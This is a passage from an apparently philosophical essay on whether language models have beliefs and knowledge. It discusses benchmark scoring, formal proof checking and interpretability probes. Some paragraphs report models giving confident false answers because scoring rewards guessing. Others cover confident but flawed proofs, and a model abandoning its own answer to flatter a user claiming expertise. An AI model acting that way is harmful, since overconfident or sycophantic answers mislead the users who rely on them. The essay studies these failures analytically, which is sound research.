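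Shevlin makes two objections to mere roleplay. The first is practical. Readers of a novel easily remember that the characters are not real, but companies design some AI companions to make users forget it. The second is that roleplay normally requires an actor, whose real intentions explain what the character does. If a model has no mental states, something else has to explain why its character behaves so consistently. A fictionalist could compare the model to the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which several people each add to a picture or story after seeing only part of what came before. The result can make sense although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits early language models, which drifted between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a steady personality while they search the web and take in new information.

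The second objection is even stronger when applied to knowledge. An actor can play an angry person without being angry, but an actor who plays a chess grandmaster and beats real grandmasters has to be good at chess. A fictional doctor can give a correct diagnosis only if someone involved, perhaps the scriptwriter, knows some medicine or makes a lucky guess. When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, nobody could have given it the answer. So the ability is real even if the character is fictional. It doesn't follow that the model has beliefs, since a chess program also has a real ability, but calling the performance a pretence doesn't explain why the answers are right.

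Some philosophers instead treat the meaning of a chatbot's words as the fiction. Fintan Mallory has argued that these words have no literal meaning and that people treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. Users can still learn from them, much as they learn from a scientific instrument. On this account, the resulting knowledge belongs to the users.

Others compare a model to a library, whose books have meaning because of the people who wrote them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise a difficulty about new names, such as one a model invents for part of a computer program it is writing. No earlier author used the name for that part, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text. It may refer to that part because the model intended it to. Interpretationists can accept this without supposing that the model is conscious, because they ask only whether the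 intention helps to explain what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the argument as the claim that some kinds of output can have meaning only if models are genuine speakers.

### How the stance differs from virtue reliabilism

The intentional stance is meant to identify what has beliefs, and virtue reliabilism is meant to identify which beliefs are knowledge, so the two can be combined. They can also lead to very different conclusions about the same system.

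| | Intentional stance | Fictionalism | Virtue reliabilism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the ascription correct? | A real pattern in behaviour that belief and desire predict well | Its usefulness within a pretence, although it is literally false | A belief that is true because of the believer's skill |
| Does the belief have to be true? | No, though most of the system's beliefs should be | No, it only has to suit the character | Yes |
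| Do inner workings matter? | Only indirectly | No | Yes, because they help to show whether skill explains the success |
| What would defeat the ascription? | Erratic behaviour, or predictions that add nothing to what people already know | Evidence that the pretence is not useful | Falsehood, luck, or unreliability in normal conditions |
| What do the surroundings do? | They help to determine what the belief is about | They influence which story is useful | They determine whether the skill is in its proper conditions |

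A model that always gave the same wrong answer about where Balzac married would be an ideal subject for the intentional stance, because people could predict its answer perfectly, but it would not know where he married. It is harder to imagine a model that knows something but is unpredictable about it, because a model that is reliably right about something is also predictable about it.

The row on inner workings hides a real disagreement. Ned Block described an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length, all written in advance by its programmers. The machine only looks up the next reply. The intentional stance would predict its behaviour very well, yet all the intelligence seems to be the programmers'. A virtue reliabilist can say that the machine's answers are true because of the programmers' skill, not its own. Dennett's best answer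 is that no such machine could exist. The number of possible conversations grows so fast with length that storing them all would be impossible, so anything that does behave this flexibly must represent the world more compactly. That is a good reason to expect rich behaviour to come from rich inner workings, but it does not show that they are the same thing.

Virtue reliabilism also requires an explanation of each success, which predictions may not provide. If a model is right about Koraku-en only because two mistakes cancel out, anyone who asks only about that garden will ascribe a true belief to the model. Questions about the other garden would reveal the confusion, so an interpreter can often detect this kind of luck by asking enough questions. But this may take many questions, and examining the model's internal states could sometimes be quicker.

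### From fictional belief to fictional knowledge

The most direct argument from fictionalism against machine knowledge is short:

1. Knowledge requires belief.
2. A language model's beliefs are only a useful fiction.
3. So a language model's knowledge is at most a useful fiction.

The argument is valid if "fiction" means something literally false. If knowledge requires belief and a model literally has no beliefs, then it literally has no knowledge, although a character it plays may have some within the story. But if "fiction" means an abstract object such as a centre of gravity, the conclusion doesn't count against a model's knowledge, which would be as real as a badly loaded ship's tendency to capsize. Someone who accepts the second premise because Dennett called centres of gravity fictions, and then concludes that models literally have no knowledge, is using "fiction" in two different senses.

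Even if the argument succeeded, a model's answers could still be correct far more often than chance, and users could still learn from them. But we would have to give up the claim that the model itself deserves credit for a true belief.

**Real patterns are enough for belief.** The first reply denies the second premise. If ascribing beliefs to a model picks out an objective pattern in what it does, then it really has those beliefs, and no fact about its internal workings could make them fictional. This reply is stronger when a model gives consistent answers in separate conversations and acts on them in long tasks than when its answers depend on the wording of the question. Whether a model has beliefs will therefore vary by subject. It might really believe that Paris is the capital of France but have no belief about where Balzac married.

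A skill can produce something as abstract as a pattern, since people often explain patterns by their causes. Practice, for example, explains why a violinist plays in tune, which is a pattern across many notes. Similarly, what a model learned in training could explain why its stable pattern of answers about a garden is correct. The reply therefore fits Sosa's theory, but it establishes only that the model has the belief, and evidence of skill has to come from elsewhere.

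Shevlin offers a version of this reply for those who find Dennett too generous. He proposes that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with others in reasoning. Some human states are borderline cases of belief. For example, people with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often do not draw the obvious conclusions. On this approach, a language model's states are more like human beliefs than a chess computer's are, because they cover almost every subject and the model can combine them. This is plausible, but it leaves virtue reliabilists with the awkward question of how belief-like a state must be to count as knowledge.

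**Functional belief is enough.** The second reply also denies the second premise, but relies on the model's internal states instead of on how well people can predict it. If a state inside the model meets the conditions for functional belief, it is not a fiction. Some theories of belief have further conditions. Shevlin mentions an account by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum on which evidence against a belief causes discomfort, and models probably do not meet that condition. Sosa's functional beliefs do not have to meet it, however, and people's knowledge of where their furniture is does not seem to depend on whether they would be upset to find that they were wrong.

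It is difficult to show that a state is a belief and not something similar. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that people sometimes accept things they do not believe. A barrister, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent. Acceptance also guides action, but it varies with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations. Friedman and Duede argue that probes for belief cannot yet distinguish the two, and that researchers have to observe how a model behaves in many contexts.

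The distinction matters for knowledge. If a model treats a statement as true whenever the user seems to want it to be, it has a state that guides its behaviour, and the statement may happen to be true. But the model is in that state because of the user's wishes, so it isn't correct through any skill at finding the truth. This reply therefore depends on evidence about behaviour almost as much as the first does. Its advantage is that it also involves looking for the causes of a correct answer, which virtue reliabilism requires anyway.

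**Knowledge does not require belief.** The third reply accepts the second premise for the sake of argument and denies the first. Its best-known support is a case Colin Radford published in 1966. Jean is sure he has never learned any English history, but he correctly answers several questions about it, including one about the year Elizabeth I died. He thinks he is guessing, but he learned the dates at school and has forgotten doing so. Radford held that Jean knows the date without believing it. Many philosophers reply that Jean either doesn't know it or believes it without realising, and the second answer seems natural for anyone who accepts functional beliefs.

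Other support comes from research on animals. *Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026) reports that several scientists and philosophers consider knowledge more basic than belief, partly because apes and monkeys seem to recognise what others know but not what they believe. The paper argues that the evidence better fits the view that they recognise both. Even if they recognised only knowledge, this would be a fact about what primates can tell about one another, and would not show that knowledge can exist without belief. An ape might notice knowledge more easily than belief even if everyone who knows something also believes it, just as a child might recognise squares before having any idea of a rectangle.

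The know-how account from Piccinini and Hetherington is a more useful model for this reply, because it does not list belief among the parts of knowledge, though it does require a representation of the fact that can guide action. A state that meets this condition is very close to a functional belief. A virtue reliabilist, whose definition of knowledge includes belief, would therefore gain little by giving up the theory's wording to adopt the third reply, since a model without functional beliefs would probably fail the replacement test as well.

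## Measurements of how reliably models answer correctly

Developers usually measure a language model's reliability by asking it several thousand questions and publishing the percentage it answers correctly. Virtue reliabilism requires a skill to succeed often enough in normal conditions, so such a measurement is relevant. But the percentage describes performance on only one collection of questions, and anyone using it to judge whether the model knew a particular fact has to decide whether that collection is the right one for that purpose.

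### Which success rate counts

This decision is an instance of the generality problem, which Smith's belief about the maple tree illustrated. Conee and Feldman point out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that Smith is looking through a window, so she can accurately be described as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the pane of glass. People are generally very bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions.

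Suppose a language model correctly answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and that a process must be right 80% of the time to count as reliable. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Type of process | Questions asked | Correct answers | Success rate | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% | No |
| Answering capital-city questions | 200 | 184 | 92% | Yes |
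| Answering questions about capitals that are not the country's largest city | 40 | 26 | 65% | No |
| Naming Australia's capital in response to different wordings | 50 | 49 | 98% | Yes |

The model and its answer are the same in every row, and only the description of the process changes. An even narrower description, such as answering this question in these words on this occasion, would give every true answer, including a lucky guess, a rate of 100%, so requiring reliability would add nothing to requiring truth.

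Conee and Feldman think that a reliabilist needs a general rule for picking the relevant type of belief-forming process. Choosing a type for each case to match the verdict one already favours is like explaining the result of a horse race by saying that the winner was "the suitable type" of horse. The rule also has to give plausible verdicts, and it cannot rely on a prior judgment about how good the believer's evidence is. They argue that everyday categories are too broad to supply such a rule. A hasty glance is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. They think scientific categories also fail, because a single act of seeing falls under several sciences, each with its own classifications, and they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

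Michael Bishop argues that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, so it gives no special reason to reject reliabilism. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that process reliabilism has a version of its own. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, argues that part of the dispute is empirical, because it depends on how often people agree about whether someone is reliable. If they usually agree, they must be picking out similar types without being told which to use. This is less help with language models, which people have been judging for only a few years, and in practice whoever writes a test chooses the type.

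*Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) examines Juan Comesaña's solution, which ties the relevant type to whatever the belief is based on. This suits virtue reliabilism fairly well, since Sosa wants to know which skill made the belief true. The relevant questions would then be those the model answers with the same ability. If the model retrieves all capitals in the same way, its 92% is the relevant figure. If it tends to name the largest city and has learned a few famous exceptions, the third row matters more. A score alone does not show which ability produced an answer, but the pattern of mistakes gives some indication. If most of the 14 wrong answers in that row name the largest city, the second explanation is more likely.

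### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

A model can also decline to answer, and a simple percentage treats this as a mistake. For a reliabilist the two are quite different. Goldman's processes produce beliefs, and a model that outputs "I don't know" has not produced a false one. Its reliability is the share of correct answers among the questions it attempts:

reliability = correct ÷ (correct + wrong)

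This figure should be reported with the share of questions the model attempts. A model that answered only one question in a thousand, but always correctly, would be perfectly reliable and have very little knowledge.

SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, keeps the three outcomes apart. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. In September 2025 OpenAI published these results for two of its smaller models:

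| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct among those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on the usual measure, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-thinking-mini does answer, it is almost twice as likely to be right. Neither model is close to reliable on these questions.

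A low score on SimpleQA does not make a model unreliable in everyday use. Conee and Feldman borrow William Alston's definition, on which a process is reliable if it would mostly yield truths across a wide range of situations that people typically encounter. SimpleQA was built by looking for questions that an earlier model got wrong, so it is much harder than a typical day's questions. Its scores are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor estimate of how often a user will receive a correct answer.

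In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 questions in six broad subject areas. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and a refusal scores nothing, with the total scaled to between −100 and 100. In the first results, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The other models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Models from three companies led in the six areas, so which model is most reliable depends on the subject.

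Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures don't measure how often the best current models answer correctly. They still show how much the assessment of a model can depend on how refusals are scored.

### Why a test can encourage guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that models give confident false answers partly because the usual scoring rewards them for it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

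- p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p if it answers
- 0 if it says that it doesn't know

Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Likewise, a student has no reason to leave a blank in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the prominent tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers want high scores on these tests, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

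Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and penalise each wrong answer by t/(1 − t) points. A model then gains by answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, and with 90% it costs nine. AA-Omniscience deducts one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The rule works well only if the model can tell roughly how likely it is to be right, which is a matter of calibration.

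Kalai and colleagues also explain why models make such mistakes even before anyone scores their answers. A network can learn spelling from its regularities, but people's birthdays follow no pattern. The network is unlikely to learn a birthday that appears only once in the training text, though it learns very well what a sentence about a birthday looks like. On their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get roughly a fifth or more of birthday questions wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but scoring that rewards guesses works against this.

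The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. Developers do not have to train for the highest possible test score, and the results for GPT-5-thinking-mini suggest that accepting a slightly lower score can lead to far fewer wrong answers.

For virtue reliabilism, guessing also makes correct answers harder to interpret. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers on a four-option multiple-choice test and picks at random for the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 70% then implies that k is 60%. The other ten percentage points come from lucky guesses, so one in seven of the correct answers is not apt. Real guesses are seldom completely random, because a model can often rule out an option or two, and it is unclear how much skill a partly informed guess must involve before its success counts as knowledge.

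### The platypus test

Even when a model is not guessing, one correct answer is weak evidence that it has the belief it seems to express. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Defining Knowledge* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. When asked, the model correctly answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals.

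Whether the model knew that platypuses are mammals depends on which definition of knowledge one applies. Fierro and colleagues adapted five from philosophers and worked out how each could apply to a language model:

| Definition, and the philosopher it draws on | What the model needs | Verdict on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | High confidence in a truth and in everything that follows from it, with no conflicting beliefs | Does not know |
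| Justified true belief (Nozick) | High confidence in a truth, and a sound justification | Knows |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | The statement is in the model's store of knowledge | Knows, if being able to state it is enough |
| Virtue (Zagzebski) | A true belief whose cause is motivated only by truthfulness | No verdict |
| Useful prediction (Austin) | A belief that probably leads to other true and relevant beliefs | Knows |

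The model met the second definition by explaining step by step what mammals are, which of their features platypuses have, and why platypuses count as mammals although they lack some of the usual features. It met the last because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in nearly every case. Fierro and colleagues recommend against the third definition because its simplest reading implies that a model knows whatever it says. They reached no conclusion on the fourth, which would require evidence that the model can distinguish reliable training text from unreliable text, or that it actually used a reliable document it had been given.

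The failure on the first definition is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly". Someone can say that birds fly and that penguins don't without denying that penguins are birds. A biology teacher could easily have given all of Llama's answers. Asking whether any mammals lay eggs would have been more revealing. The definition also requires the model to believe everything that follows from a belief, which no person does. Fierro and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would sample many implications, whereas theirs covered only one or two.

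The success on the second definition is open to the opposite objection. The model gave its explanation only when someone asked for one in a separate prompt, so the explanation may be correct but unrelated to why the model first answered yes.

The five definitions do not include Sosa's theory, because the one based on virtue follows Zagzebski. The original question about platypuses had only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. A test closer to Sosa's theory would include questions, worded in many ways, about echidnas, bats, whales and some furry-looking animals that are not mammals. Success on all of these would suggest that an ability to classify animals explains the answer about platypuses.

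### The same question in other words

Researchers long judged language models' knowledge by a more lenient standard than any philosopher in the table would accept. Fierro and colleagues trace it to a 2019 study by Petroni and colleagues, which counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the gap in a single sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model might answer Berlin there and Hamburg for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __", so later researchers began to require correct answers across paraphrases.

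Two models can have the same average accuracy but differ in how consistently they answer reworded questions. Suppose every question in a test has five wordings, and two models each score 90% on each wording. If the first model's success on one wording is independent of its success on the others, it will get all five right for only about 59% of the questions, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the second model always gets all five right or all five wrong, it will get all five right for 90% of the questions. The second model behaves as if a single lasting state produced all its answers about a fact, as one would expect from functional belief and Davies's account of tacit knowledge, while the first model's answers seem to depend on the wording.

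Recent studies find that models remain sensitive to wording, though they disagree about how much. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased all the questions in six common tests and gave them to 34 models. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell significantly, so ordinary test scores probably exaggerate how well models can answer questions whose exact wording they have not seen before. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), by Hua and colleagues, attributes much of the apparent inconsistency to crude marking. When a program accepts only one wording, it rejects correct answers that the model phrases differently in response to another prompt. The results became much steadier when a second language model judged whether the answers had the right meaning.

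Both findings could be right, because Lunardi and colleagues changed the questions, while Hua and colleagues mainly varied the instructions around them. A fall in accuracy caused by marking errors does not count against a model's skill, but one that remains after careful marking does, because every approach considered earlier treats clear rewordings of common questions as normal conditions.

Consistency about implications is harder to measure, because every fact has an unlimited number of them. One solution is to test only closely related implications. Fierro and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers altered a model's weights to change which football team it named for Lionel Messi, then asked which league he played in and where he lived. If only the team name changes, the alteration has affected the model's wording more than a belief about Messi. Researchers could ask similar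 questions about facts that a model learned through ordinary training.

Consistency can also come from outside the model. Kassner and colleagues gave a language model a "belief bank" that stores its earlier answers, and a separate program that looks for the set of answers with the fewest serious conflicts. The whole system can be more consistent than the model alone. A virtue reliabilist would have to decide whether the resulting beliefs belong to the model or to the system, and the same issue arises on a much larger scale in mathematics.

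### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts concerned 372 problems. The problems are a good test of whether a model only repeats what people have written, because nobody had published solutions to them.

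Mathematics is also unusual in that a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, provided the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers that had none. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

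Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is not an error rate because experts have not finished reading the papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, which would be a remarkable rate for open problems, but some of the unpublished attempts may have solved less interesting problems. It also matters whether the rest ended in false proofs or in admissions of failure. The prompt probably discouraged such admissions, because it told the model to present a full solution even if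 the problem was "open", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well.

First Proof, an earlier test, shows how a model can behave without a checker. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians posed ten research problems whose solutions they had never put online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that leading systems of the time, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. Those systems clearly had some mathematical ability, but a reader who trusted their proofs would usually have been misled. In a separate attempt with a model still in training, OpenAI believed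 that at least six of its solutions were probably correct.

### What the checker contributes

A proof that passes a check in Lean is correct, but it may not prove what the paper says it does. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as properly written but would reject any proof of it. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise.

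The checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. It is no reason to doubt the many proofs that do not exploit it, but it shows that Lean's reliability also depends on its programmers.

Even if the checker is perfect and the statements are right, a model's accuracy after checking does not show how reliable the model is without the checker. If one model writes a correct proof in 5% of its attempts and another does so in 95%, and Lean removes every failure, all the surviving proofs from both models will be correct.

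Still, Lean does much less than Temp's hidden helper, because it can reject a bad proof but cannot supply a good one. A program that wrote random lines of Lean would almost never produce a proof of a deep theorem for Lean to accept. When a new proof passes, it exists mainly because of the model's skill at finding it, although people can rely on the whole set of accepted proofs mainly because Lean checks them.

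Virtue reliabilists need to distinguish these two achievements. The model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a real skill at discovery, just as a skilled prospector can fail to find gold most of the time. But if it believes each proof as soon as it writes it, 95% of those beliefs are badly founded, and it is hard to say that the model knows the other 5% of its proofs are correct. It is much less skilled at judging proofs than at finding them. The model that succeeds in 95% of its attempts could plausibly know that a proof is correct before anyone checks it in Lean.

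The case is different if the model runs the checker itself and uses the result. In August 2026, Anthropic used Claude in this way to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. A team of Claude agents worked largely on their own for eleven days, writing intermediate statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. Human staff set some priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents also built on libraries of proofs written by other people. If an agent responds to a failed check by finding and repairing the faulty step, the check is part of how it works, much as a mathematician uses pencil and paper to avoid mistakes. It would then be reasonable to credit the agents with a skill that includes using Lean, even if they would be much less reliable without it.

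If a company runs the checker afterwards and the model never receives the result, the reliable skill belongs only to the larger system. That system may include people, since someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He does not think he knows they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Under Sosa's lower standard, a reader who sensibly trusts a reliable checker could have animal knowledge that a theorem is true without understanding why, much as Morris can know where the Sears Tower is.

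A model's written proof can also differ from its Lean code. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, with a written proof and a version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not the written proof. If the written proof contained a serious mistake, a model that believed the theorem because of it would be right by luck, but a model that relied on the Lean proof could be right through skill.

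## Evidence from inside the network

Virtue reliabilism requires, for knowledge, that a model's skill explain its correct answers, and an accuracy score does not show whether it does. We mostly have to infer why a person answered correctly from what they say and do, but researchers can record every number a language model computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and run the model again. The main difficulty is working out what the numbers represent.

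### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. She gives it a few thousand sentences that she has already sorted and records its activity at one layer. For each sentence this is a list of numbers, h, with 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that researchers often use. She then trains a probe, a simple classifier that receives only h and predicts whether the subject is plural. The most common kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

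P(plural) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activity contains information about whether the subject is plural. The probe's weights w define a direction in the space of possible activity, which is why researchers talk about finding a "direction" for a feature.

Information can be present without having any effect. A laptop's heat, for example, carries information about how hard its processor is working but normally doesn't affect the result of the calculation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore combine two conditions from philosophical theories of representation. A state has to carry information about something, and the system has to use that information to guide what it does. Probes test the first condition and interventions test the second. In an intervention, the researcher changes the part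 of the network's activity that the probe relies on, leaves the rest alone and lets the network continue. After "I ate these", for example, changing the network's encoding of "these" from plural to singular should make "apple" a more likely next word than "apples".

A belief must also be capable of being false, and Millière and Buckner describe a test for this. Suppose the network writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe classifies the network's activity as plural, and changing that activity to singular corrects the verb, the network probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject. The test assumes that the activity has the function of representing the subject's number. As with Millikan's theory, something must give it that function, such as the training that shaped it.

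### Othello-GPT

In the classic experiment of this kind, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. In the game, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained the model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, and never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves in games it had not seen.

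Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this figure could mislead, because a powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves from the activity, learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the position itself. The board would then be represented in the probe and not in Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues addressed this by editing the activity so that a disc changed colour according to the probe. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to match the edited board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. Later researchers found that the board could be read with a simple linear probe, which is much less able to compute the position itself.

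Othello-GPT therefore has states that represent the board and guide the moves it chooses, which makes them close to functional beliefs about a very small world. Othello is a favourable case, however, because legal moves are hard to predict without tracking the discs. Ordinary training text contains mistakes, jokes and novels, and a network can predict much of it without tracking what is true.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

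In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking for beliefs in ordinary language models by searching for an internal marker of truth, a state that the model uses to mark a sentence as true or false and then to work out what to write. They set four conditions, each of which a marker can meet to some degree.

| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
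|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marker is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned | It marks "Paris is in Australia" as true |
| Coherence | The marker respects logic and sameness of meaning | It marks "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than seven" as false |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the marker works for every subject | The method works for numbers but not for cities |
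| Use | The model relies on the marker when it produces its output | Reversing the marker makes no difference to any answer |

High accuracy does not show that a probe detects truth, because researchers have to train probes on settled facts, and among settled facts truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to confirm online or being believed by most Westerners. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained apparently successful probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that these probes had not detected truth by adding negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

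### Markers of truth

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a better candidate in 2023, a direction that separated true statements from false ones across several subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that receives only the wording of each sentence. In one test, both were trained on sentences about which of two numbers was larger or smaller, then tested on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. The wording classifier was right 49% of the time, which is about chance. The probes were right 97% of the time on models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, so similar wording cannot explain their accuracy.

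The marker was accurate on a subject far from its training examples, but it was unreliable in a second comparison, which used a closely related subject. The probe and the wording classifier were trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences. The probe was right only 7% of the time on the smaller model and 55% on the larger one. The wording classifier got every sentence wrong, presumably because the pairs of numbers that make one kind of sentence true make the other kind false.

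Some of this inconsistency comes from differences in which layer researchers examine. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models. They measured the chance that a probe scores a true statement higher than a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guesswork and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes scored about 0 on negated statements. These layers seemed to encode the link between Paris and France but not the effect of the word "not". By the middle layers, the probes handled negation well.

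This makes Levinstein and Herrmann's result less damaging than it first appeared, since a probe that fails on negations may be reading the network before the network has finished processing the sentence. But Poulis and colleagues found the markers reliable mainly for recalled facts, and much weaker when the model had to work something out and keep intermediate results, as in checking whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

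*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on uniformity. The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. These probes did little better than chance when the model had dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, or when the researchers had told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some markers of truth that work in almost every domain and others that work only for one kind of truth.

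The failure on flattery may help the case for attributing beliefs to models. Friedman and Duede worried that probes could not tell belief from mere acceptance. If a model is in a recognisably different state when it gives in to a user than when it gives its own answer, researchers may be able to tell belief from acceptance. However, they would have to include examples of flattery in the probe's training, and the probe could still miss a kind of insincerity that nobody had thought of.

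Ying and colleagues also tested use. They took 1,024 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then pushed the activity of a smaller Llama model along the various truth directions and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

On average, the specialised directions raised this figure by 0.05, so the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects were small and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specialised ones, and that a probe can detect the blend even though the model does not use it.

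Current markers of truth therefore meet the accuracy condition for simple facts and partly meet the coherence condition. The uniformity and use conditions are harder to meet together, because the model does not seem to rely on the marker that works most widely. Nobody has yet found a marker that clearly meets all four conditions.

The lack of a uniform marker of truth is a weaker objection to functional belief than it may seem. People can have functional beliefs about where their furniture is without marking sentences such as "there is a chair here" as true. A model could likewise have a state that represents Paris as being in France and guides its answers, without a general marker of truth. The coherence and use of that state would still matter, but the model would not have to mark truth the same way across every subject.

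### Unfamiliar wording

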